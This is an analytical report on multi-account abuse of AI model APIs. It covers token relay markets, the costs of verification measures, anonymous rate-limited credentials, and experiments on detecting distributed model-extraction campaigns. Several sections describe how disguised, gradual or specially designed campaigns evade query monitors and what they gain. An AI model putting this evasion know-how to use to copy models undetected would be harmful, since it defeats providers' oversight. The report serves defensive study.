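- Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, reports that the ten cheapest relays he tracks sell at 94 to 98% below list price. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. He puts this at 13 cents of usage per dollar spent, but his own numbers give about 13 hundredths of a yuan per dollar of usage, which is far cheaper.
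- Stripe, a payments company, suspected that 7.4% of customer sign-ups at AI companies involved one party with several accounts, according to Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*.
- Okta counted 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video service from 251 network addresses. Its August analysis dates them to the three years before July 2026, while Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, also for Okta, puts them in a single month. That is the difference between about 90 attempts a day and 3,500.

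Hou and colleagues' own counts are easier to check, because they come from public code and published terms. They found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into separate APIs, 93% of which began in 2026. Of the 1,588 routes to a model in these projects, 304 could use any of several accounts. Of the 62 AI services whose terms they read, 35 restricted holding several accounts or claiming free allowances repeatedly, and the other 27 did not mention either.

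### Measures that make extra accounts expensive

A measure works best if each account costs an attacker a lot and an honest newcomer little. The table compares some measures against the attack with 3,333 accounts that each send 100 requests a day. The honest customer sends 40 a day, the median in the running example. The $20 in the last row is an assumed price for borrowing someone's identity.

| Measure | Extra cost to the attacker | Burden on the honest customer |
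|---|---|---|
| Phone check at the US price | $867 | Needs a phone |
| Phone check at the Japanese price | $16,400 | Needs a phone and, to get one, identification |
| Ending a $100 free credit | $150,000 | Pays $18 a month from the start |
| Prepayment for 100,000 answers | $4.85 million | Pays $1,500, enough for almost seven years |
| Identity document, one account per person | $67,000 | Shows a document |

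Prepayment seems to be the most powerful of these, but it depends on the low allowance. Atli and colleagues suggested that providers could in theory charge customers up front for more than 100,000 queries, which would make attacks through many accounts too expensive. Under the limit of 6,560 queries a day, each of the attacker's 51 accounts would use up its prepaid $1,500 in about 15 days, so the attacker would lose nothing by paying in advance. It would lose money only if it couldn't use the queries it bought. An honest newcomer would also lose money on unused queries, and Atli and colleagues objected that up-front charges shut out people who cannot afford them. A refundable deposit would be fairer to newcomers, but an attacker whose accounts weren't closed would get it back too.

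Raising the price of a phone check can also burden honest users without affecting attackers. Maleki and colleagues calculated how various measures would affect an attacker who needs 60 accounts and buys SIM cards at 42 cents, each good for five accounts. If verification codes cost a cent more, an honest user pays the extra cent, while the attacker, who doesn't buy codes, pays nothing more. Capping each number at three accounts raises the attacker's bill from $5.38 to $8.74 and leaves the price of a single account unchanged. But the cap also hurts some honest users, such as families that share a number, and $8.74 is still only about 15 cents per account.

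Caps per network address work in the same way. The sign-up attempts that Okta recorded averaged 418 per address, so a cap of five accounts per address would have admitted at most 1,255 of the 105,000. But everyone at a university may share one address, and an attacker may obtain more addresses. Loosening a cap can also make an attack cheaper. In 2023 Tor, a volunteer network that hides its users' locations, raised the number of relay servers allowed per address from two to eight. According to Maleki and colleagues' model, this made it 8 to 72% cheaper to run a quarter of the servers that hold Tor's directory of hidden services, depending on how expensive addresses are compared with servers.

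A card check lets the provider count accounts per payment card, but Lenhard describes merchants who sell virtual cards that pass American and European billing checks. Business verification should be harder to pass repeatedly, since every extra account needs another registered company. The reward for passing is also larger. AI start-ups can apply to Google for up to $350,000 in credit, as much as 3,500 free credits of $100. The reseller Ecomagent claims to use start-up credit to sell cheap access to Claude. Anthropic has also alleged that MiniMax used a shell company for its relay, so a registered name does not establish who is behind an account.

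Okta recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a cryptographic key on the user's device. It says that attackers cannot create passkeys in bulk and that it has not seen any used in a sign-up fraud campaign. Okta sells passkey support, though, and attackers have little reason to use passkeys while few services require them at sign-up. A passkey shows that the same device has come back, but the device's owner may still have other accounts.

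### What providers ask for

Anthropic has gone furthest towards checking identities. According to Okta, it said in April 2026 that it would require holders of some new accounts to show a government-issued document and take a live selfie through the verification company Persona. The full five-hour allowance on its $200 plan also depends on verification. Anthropic has also restricted sales to subsidiaries of firms from regions where it does not offer its models, such as China.

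Okta reports that Google Cloud requires a payment card before it gives a new customer free credit. Maleki and colleagues add that Google limits how many accounts can be created with one phone number but doesn't publish the limit. OpenAI requires a customer to spend $5 to reach its first paid tier. People sell phone verifications for OpenAI accounts, which suggests that OpenAI also asks at least some customers for a phone number. It warns that using or reselling its API from unsupported countries may lead to suspension.

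The $5 is charged for each account, but it also buys $5 worth of answers, so it costs the attacker almost nothing if the account survives long enough to use them. An identity document can limit each person to one account, but only if the provider compares documents across accounts and requires one for every account that can reach a high limit. If it checks only some new accounts, an attacker can abandon those and continue with the rest.

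### Who else pays for verification

Every check excludes somebody. A student may have no payment card, and a refugee may have no valid passport. The $1,500 prepayment would exclude the shop that wants to sort its reviews, even though the shop might never send 100,000 of them.

Verification also creates records that can leak. Kirk analysed data that thieves had taken from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries and posted online in August 2026. The data contained thousands of working login sessions for large technology and AI companies. Nearly 18% of one common type of login token included names, phone numbers or email addresses in readable form. A leak would do much more harm if the provider also kept passport scans and photographs of faces, because customers can't replace their faces as they can a stolen key.

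The stolen sessions belong to accounts that have already passed their checks, so the thief gets the owner's verification along with the allowance. Stricter checks at sign-up make these accounts more valuable and theft more attractive. Verified accounts are also for sale. DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* describes a Chinese-language shop offering TikTok accounts that have already passed China's real-name check.

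Real people may also lend or sell their accounts. Hou and colleagues found that 48 of the 62 services restrict account sharing, but the provider still sees a genuine document and a genuine face. At $20 per person, an attacker could rent the 51 identities needed under the limit of 6,560 a day for $1,020. A low starting allowance therefore still matters when the provider checks everyone's identity, because the attacker then has to find 3,333 willing people instead of 51.

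### Limits on people the provider cannot identify

*Anonymous credentials* partly solve the privacy problem. An issuer checks a person once and signs a secret that stays on the person's device. The device can later prove that it holds a valid signature without revealing which one, so the model provider learns that an issuer has checked the customer but not who the customer is.

Such a credential can also carry a rate limit. Suppose the limit is 100 requests a day. For each request, the device computes a serial number from its secret, the date and a counter that runs from 1 to 100, and attaches a proof that the counter is within that range. The server refuses any serial number it has already received. To send a 101st request, the device would have to reuse a counter value and therefore a serial number. The server enforces the limit without being able to tell which requests came from the same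 device, because the serial numbers look unrelated. Lending the credential gives no extra requests, since every copy produces the same 100 serial numbers each day.

The Internet Engineering Task Force published Privacy Pass, a standard for single-use anonymous tokens, in 2024, and engineers have since drafted versions that allow a fixed number of uses. The model providers' published rules still count requests by named organisation, project or subscription.

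Providers have practical reasons to link requests to customers. Customers pay for most requests, and ordinary payment reveals who they are. A provider that can't connect a customer's requests can't see that 3,500 accounts are sending the same prompt, which was part of Anthropic's evidence against Alibaba. The issuer also still has to make sure nobody gets two credentials, so it becomes the trusted authority that Douceur's result requires.

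A provider could accept anonymous credentials for a small daily allowance and ask for a name above it. In the running example, 73% of customers send no more than 100 requests on a given day, so with an allowance of 100, most could remain anonymous on most days. An attacker who wanted 10 million answers in a month without giving a name would need credentials from about 3,333 different people.

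## Experiments on detecting accounts that act together

Under a limit of 6,560 requests a day per account, someone with 50 accounts can send 328,000 requests a day. They could collect the 100,000 answers in the running example in under eight hours, using less than a third of each account's daily allowance. If the provider knew that one party held all 50 accounts, it could count their requests against a single allowance, and the attack would again take 15 days. Payment details and identity documents can link accounts, but a careful attacker uses different ones for each account. The provider then has to detect the group from its requests alone.

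### Judging one account at a time

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes an early detector of attempts to copy an image classifier. Attackers at the time had few real images of the right kind, so they also sent artificial ones. PRADA measures the distances between a client's successive queries. These roughly follow a bell curve for honest clients, and PRADA raises an alarm when they do not. It detected every model-copying attack published until then, with no false alarms.

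PRADA's results depended on the artificial pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA unsuitable against Knockoff nets, the attack that sends 100,000 ordinary photographs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) applied PRADA's original procedure to written questions and found it no better than chance, with alarms raised on 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers.

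Chen, Carlini and Wagner studied query-based adversarial attacks, in which the attacker sends many nearly identical images, in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). In their defense, the server stores each account's recent queries and compares every new image with the most similar earlier ones from the same account. If the average distance is too small, the provider closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images, sent in random order, would trigger it. At that rate, a customer who sends 1,000 images a day would trigger about one false alarm a day, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

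They measured the defence by the number of accounts an attacker would have to open, assuming each one requires something like a valid card or phone number. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) objects that accounts are so cheap that an attacker can easily break the scheme. *Blacklight* (2020) compares each query with those from all accounts, so opening more accounts doesn't help. But honest customers also send similar images, such as successive stills from a security camera, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) warns that both methods may flag them.

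A shared record of queries is less useful against model copying, because a copier usually wants answers to many different questions. SEAT, which is designed to detect copying, also closes accounts one by one. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), SEAT can force an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to steal one model. At the US price of 26 cents per phone verification, verifying 65 accounts costs $16.90.

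### Giving each account different answers

A provider can also make answers from different accounts hard to combine, without knowing which accounts belong together. *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) does this for encoders, which are models that turn an image or text into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar inputs get similar embeddings, and customers use embeddings to train small models of their own.

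B4B divides the space of possible embeddings into 4,096 buckets and tracks how many each account has reached. A customer with one task, such as recognising house numbers, stays in a small part of the space. In the experiments, three such tasks filled less than 30% of the buckets after 50,000 queries. Copying the whole encoder requires varied images, which filled about 80% after 100,000 queries. B4B adds random noise to the embeddings that grows exponentially with the share of buckets filled, so honest customers hardly notice it.

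An attacker could use several accounts and keep each one's queries within a small region of the embedding space. B4B therefore also applies a different transformation to each account's embeddings, such as shuffling the order of the numbers. An honest customer can still train on them because the order is the same every time. An attacker who wants to combine embeddings from several accounts first has to work out how they correspond, which uses up queries and introduces errors.

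The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object, where guessing would score 10%.

| Who sent the queries | Defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | None | 90.4% |
| Honest customer | B4B | 90.2% |
| Attacker, one account, 100,000 queries | None | 68.1% |
| Attacker, one account, 50,000 queries | B4B | 35.7% |
| Attacker, one account, 100,000 queries | B4B | 12.0% |
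| Attacker, two accounts, 50,000 queries each | B4B | 39.6% |
| Attacker, six accounts, about 16,700 queries each | B4B | 26.6% |

The second account raised the copy's accuracy by only four points over a single account that stopped at 50,000 queries, and adding more accounts made the copy worse. With ten accounts, the attacker would have used all the queries to match embeddings. These results are for a total of about 100,000 queries, and an attacker who could make many more might do better.

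The method also relies on answers that are lists of numbers, because a provider can't shuffle the words of a written answer. Khilar cites a 2026 proposal for language models that gives the random choices in each answer a private starting point, so that answers collected through several accounts are less useful for training.

### Comparing a window of traffic with normal traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's own detector tests whether the mix of subjects in a window of 1,500 queries differs from that of past honest traffic, regardless of how many accounts sent the queries. Several hundred questions about heart medication in one window may therefore stand out, although a single one would not.

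The detector first converts every query to an embedding. It then measures the difference between the window and a sample of past honest queries with a standard statistic called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both sets of queries come from the same mix, the three averages are nearly equal and the score is close to zero. If the window contains a cluster of unusual questions, those questions resemble one another more than they resemble the sample, and the score rises. The detector averages the score over 20 samples of honest traffic.

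Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from 1,000 comparisons between pairs of honest samples, so the detector needs no examples of attacks. They tested it on 14 combinations of attacker and honest queries. The attackers' queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The honest queries came from public collections of chats, film reviews, news and questions.

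The table gives the share of windows that raised an alarm. *Mahalanobis distance* scores how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues adapted this method and PRADA to work on the same windows.

| Attacker's share of the window | MMD | Mahalanobis distance | PRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 14.2% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 18.9% |
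| 10% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 91.9% | 58.2% |
| 50% | 100% | 99.0% | 66.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The low false-alarm rate matters because a provider tests many windows. The 2,000 customers in the running example send about 246,000 requests a day, which fill 164 windows. Staff would see a false alarm about every two days at a rate of 0.3%, and 23 a day at 14.2%.

But an attacker sending 6,560 requests a day would contribute only 2.6% of this traffic, below the smallest share tested. To get the share above 5%, the provider would have to test smaller groups of customers separately. Each group would then take longer to fill a window, and the detector works poorly on smaller windows. In tests on five of the combinations, with the attacker contributing 5% of the traffic, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

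Liu and colleagues also tested attackers who chose their queries to avoid detection. At a 5% share, the detector caught 70% to 78% of these windows, compared with 84% without evasion, and at 10% or more it caught all of them. Evasion reduced the accuracy of the attackers' copies from 76.4% to about 67%. The test covered one extraction method and one task, and Liu and colleagues say that stronger attackers could do better.

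Abuse hidden in the honest sample degraded the detector more. When attackers' queries made up 1% of the sample, the detector caught 31% of windows with a 5% share, about half as many as before. When they made up 5%, it raised alarms on 62.7% of honest windows, because honest traffic no longer matched the contaminated sample.

The honest queries used for testing came from the same collections as those used to set the threshold, so legitimate usage had not changed between the two. When Khilar ran the MMD test on real chats from successive weeks, the false alarm rate was 11.6%, against a target of 1%. The test detected 60% of the campaigns that asked mathematics questions.

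### Looking for groups in real chats

Khilar's *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, an October 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, examines what a provider can learn when it can link accounts only through their queries. It uses WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and treats each anonymised network address as an account, though several people may share an address.

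Khilar designed the detectors using about a million messages from April 2023 to April 2024. Results on those messages could overstate how well the detectors work, because he had adjusted the detectors after seeing earlier results on the same messages. He therefore froze the design and ran it once on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024. He also wrote down 184 predictions before running the experiments and published the 74 that failed.

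Each test replaced 50 ordinary accounts with 50 from one simulated campaign. The campaign accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or 33 each, as many as typical accounts that week, so a limit on volume could not distinguish them from ordinary accounts. Most campaigns took their questions from public training sets, such as collections of mathematics problems.

The detectors summarise each account by the subjects it asks about, allow for what ordinary users asked in the previous four weeks, and look for a group of accounts that differ from normal in the same way. Khilar compared three versions:

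- The *two-scale* test looks for a group whose questions concentrate on a broad subject without being near-copies of one another.
- The *direction* test, which he calls hollowed selection, ignores how far each account departs from normal and compares only the direction in which it departs.
- The *several-group* test also compares directions, but it scores up to 20 candidate groups and keeps the highest score.

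The experiments used thresholds set from whole past weeks of traffic. Shuffling accounts or queries to simulate normal traffic would be easier, but it breaks up the groups of honest accounts that the detector has to tolerate, so the threshold comes out too low. Thresholds set once from early weeks also failed, raising false alarms in 12% of later weeks of honest traffic when the target was 1%.

The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm on the 17 later weeks. In the rows with added accounts, an alarm counts only if the same week raised none without those accounts.

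| Accounts added to the week | Two-scale | Direction | Several-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 1.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Plain campaign, mathematics | 86% | 100% | 97% |
| Disguised campaign | 0% | 57% | 0% |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Honest evaluation of a model, ten accounts | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| Honest evaluation of a model, three accounts | 88% | 34% | 93% |

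Detectors that judged accounts individually caught at most 1% of the same plain campaign in the earlier weeks. Comparing accounts caught far more of it, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Only the direction test still caught disguised campaigns, whose accounts look more like ordinary users. Its detection rate for them ranged from 50% to 96%, depending on the simulated campaign, the method of computing embeddings and the number of accounts in the week.

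An alarm identifies only part of a campaign. When the two-scale test fired in the earlier weeks, 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, but they made up only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. In one experiment, an attacker could influence which accounts an early version flagged, so that it found five and missed the other 45. The direction test still flagged about half of those 45.

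### Why ordinary users set the threshold

Honest users also act together without meaning to. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's programs may send similar requests from several accounts. To avoid regular false alarms, a detector has to set its threshold above the score of each week's most distinctive honest group. So it detects a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that group. Khilar calls this the *benign-coordination barrier*.

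The barrier depends on the provider's own customers, and a provider can measure it without having seen an attack. Khilar compared the strongest pattern shared among real accounts with the strongest one left after he shuffled the queries randomly between accounts. In the earlier weeks the real pattern was 1.14 times as strong, so honest accounts were hardly more coordinated than chance would produce. In the 17 later weeks it was 2.22 times as strong. Because the ratio changed within a single service, a provider has to keep measuring.

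He also proves a limit for campaigns that behave exactly like honest groups. Suppose an honest group that asks the same kinds of questions as the campaign appears in a given week with probability π. A week with the campaign then looks the same as a week with that group, so any test raises an alarm equally often in both. If the test may raise false alarms in at most a share α of honest weeks, then

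chance of catching the campaign ≤ α / π

If such a group appears in one week out of five and the provider tolerates 1% false alarms, it can catch the campaign at most 5% of the time. If one appears every week, that maximum falls to 1%, the same as the false-alarm rate. More computing power or a better detector would not help, because there is no difference in the queries to detect.

Relays may fall under this limit, since they forward real people's questions. The relay that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot sent about six requests a day per account. If each account's questions follow the same pattern as an ordinary customer's, no test based on queries alone can tell them apart. But relays may differ in ways a detector could use. For example, an account that mixes many people's conversations may jump between subjects more than one person would. Khilar did not simulate a relay and calls doing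 so the most important remaining experiment.

If the campaign differs even slightly from honest groups, the provider can still catch it by collecting evidence for longer. The best possible test needs about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks on average, where D measures how much a week's score with the campaign differs from one without it. For α = 1%, the numerator is 4.6. A campaign with D = 0.5 a week would take about nine weeks to detect, and one that halved the difference would take 18.

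Waiting also reduces false alarms, which accumulate when a detector makes a new decision every week. In tests on the later weeks, honest traffic set off at least one weekly alarm within 16 weeks about a quarter of the time. Khilar also tested a stricter rule that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 1%. With the two-scale test, this rule took three weeks to flag a plain campaign that the weekly rule caught in the first week.

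### Where the group detectors failed

In the tests above, the campaign's 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts in a window. A real provider would have far more honest customers. When Khilar reduced the campaign's share to 2.5% or less, no detector caught campaigns reliably while keeping false alarms low. In the running example, 50 attackers among 2,000 honest customers would be about 2.4% of accounts, so the detectors would not work reliably even for this small provider.

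When Khilar specified which 50 accounts to score, the campaign still exceeded the two-scale test's threshold in every population, up to 10,000 accounts. Without that list, the test selected the wrong accounts, and its detection rate fell from 100% to zero as the campaign's share of accounts fell from 20% to 0.5%.

Knowing some of a campaign's accounts from another source could therefore be very useful. If the provider had already linked 30% of the accounts, for example through payment records, adding the accounts most similar to those recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign. This held for populations of up to 10,000, but the experiment assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size and used thresholds that a real provider could not have known in advance.

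Campaigns that grew slowly were the most serious threat, because they shifted the detectors' baseline just as they would shift the baseline for a rate limit. The direction test caught 98% of campaigns that arrived suddenly but 32% of those that built up gradually. The several-group test fell from 89% to zero, and the two-scale test from 80% to 2%. A long history of honest traffic did not prevent this, because the threshold is the 99th percentile of the record, so campaign traffic that makes up a little over 1% of the record can control it.

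In the earlier weeks, comparing traffic with a frozen older sample raised one detector's result for gradual campaigns from 12% to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%, more than twice the usual rate.

The detectors also cannot distinguish a copier from a customer evaluating a model. Developers often send a standard set of test questions to several models before choosing one. When Khilar simulated honest customers doing this, the direction test flagged all of those using ten accounts and 34% of those using three. The detectors react to a group of accounts that suddenly asks about an unusual subject, whatever the reason. In the earlier weeks, the two-scale test caught human-written mathematics questions more often (94%) than machine-generated ones (79%), although he designed it to recognise generated questions.

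The two-scale test caught 93% of mathematics campaigns and 62% of programming campaigns in the earlier weeks, but only 1% of campaigns that used general instructions on mixed subjects. A company that wants to copy all of a model's skills might therefore be harder to detect than one that wants a single skill.

The chats and accounts in these experiments also differ from those of a model API. WildChat contains people's conversations, while much API traffic comes from programs. Khilar excluded accounts that sent only a few queries a week, but a patient attacker could use such accounts to avoid notice. A provider could check the results on its own logs, but no provider has published such a test.

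### What undetected campaigns gained

A campaign that avoids detection may not be worth stopping if it yields little useful training data. Khilar therefore trained a small language model (360 million parameters), the *student*, on the questions and answers each campaign would have collected, and tested it on school mathematics problems. The student solved 3.5% of the problems before training. The table shows how many percentage points its score rose with 3,000 queries.

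| Campaign | Gain | Direction test caught it in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.4 points | 100% |
| Disguised | 7.6 points | 50% to 96% |
| Best campaign that escaped every detector | 4.4 points | not tested |
| Campaign designed to be hardest to detect | 2.2 points | 4% |

Campaigns that escaped all the detectors kept at most 42% of the plain campaign's gain. They needed questions that were useful for training and indistinguishable from those of ordinary users, and few questions were both. A relay would not have this problem, because its customers supply the questions.

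A different student model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions and no more than that from 900. Disguising the campaign did not reduce the gain. The student probably learned only how to format its answers.

The gains are small in absolute terms, since 4.4 points on the 400-problem test is about 18 problems. Khilar trained the weak student only twice per campaign, and its answers came from existing datasets and chat records, not from a live model. A larger student and a better source of questions could make undetected copying much more worthwhile.

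The direction test caught the plain campaign in its first week, but the campaign had already sent 1,640 queries and gained 8.8 points from them. To prevent most of the gain, the provider would also have to limit how many answers a group of accounts can collect before the first weekly check.

### Throttling at random

In Khilar's last proposal, the provider slows a group of suspicious accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches other accounts that ask similar questions. If those accounts become busier whenever the provider slows the suspects, someone may be moving work between the two groups. The test does not depend on past traffic, so an attacker cannot corrupt it by increasing usage slowly.

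In the simulation, the provider chose independently each week for 12 weeks whether to apply the slowdown, with at least one slowed and one normal week, which gives 4,094 possible schedules. It compared the change in the other accounts' traffic under the actual schedule with the change calculated under each of the other schedules. If the accounts are unrelated, the change under the actual schedule should not be unusual, even if honest traffic rises, falls or clusters for other reasons.

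When nobody was moving work, the test raised one false alarm in 120 runs. Whenever the suspects included about half of a campaign's accounts and the attacker moved the blocked work to the rest, the test detected the move. Attackers who didn't move the work lost 40% of their output. In the largest population, of 10,000 accounts, the suspects included the whole campaign, so the attacker had no other accounts to move work to and the test had nothing to measure.

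However, honest teams also move work when an account slows down, because many companies' programs do this automatically. The test flagged such a team in 82% to 98% of runs. Khilar also estimates that the provider would slow 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected, because the initial list of suspects is imperfect. These accounts would get worse service for about half of a 12-week period.

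The test also takes 12 weeks, while the attack in the running example takes ten accounts a day and a half. Random throttling could help only against campaigns that last for months, such as those that relays supply.
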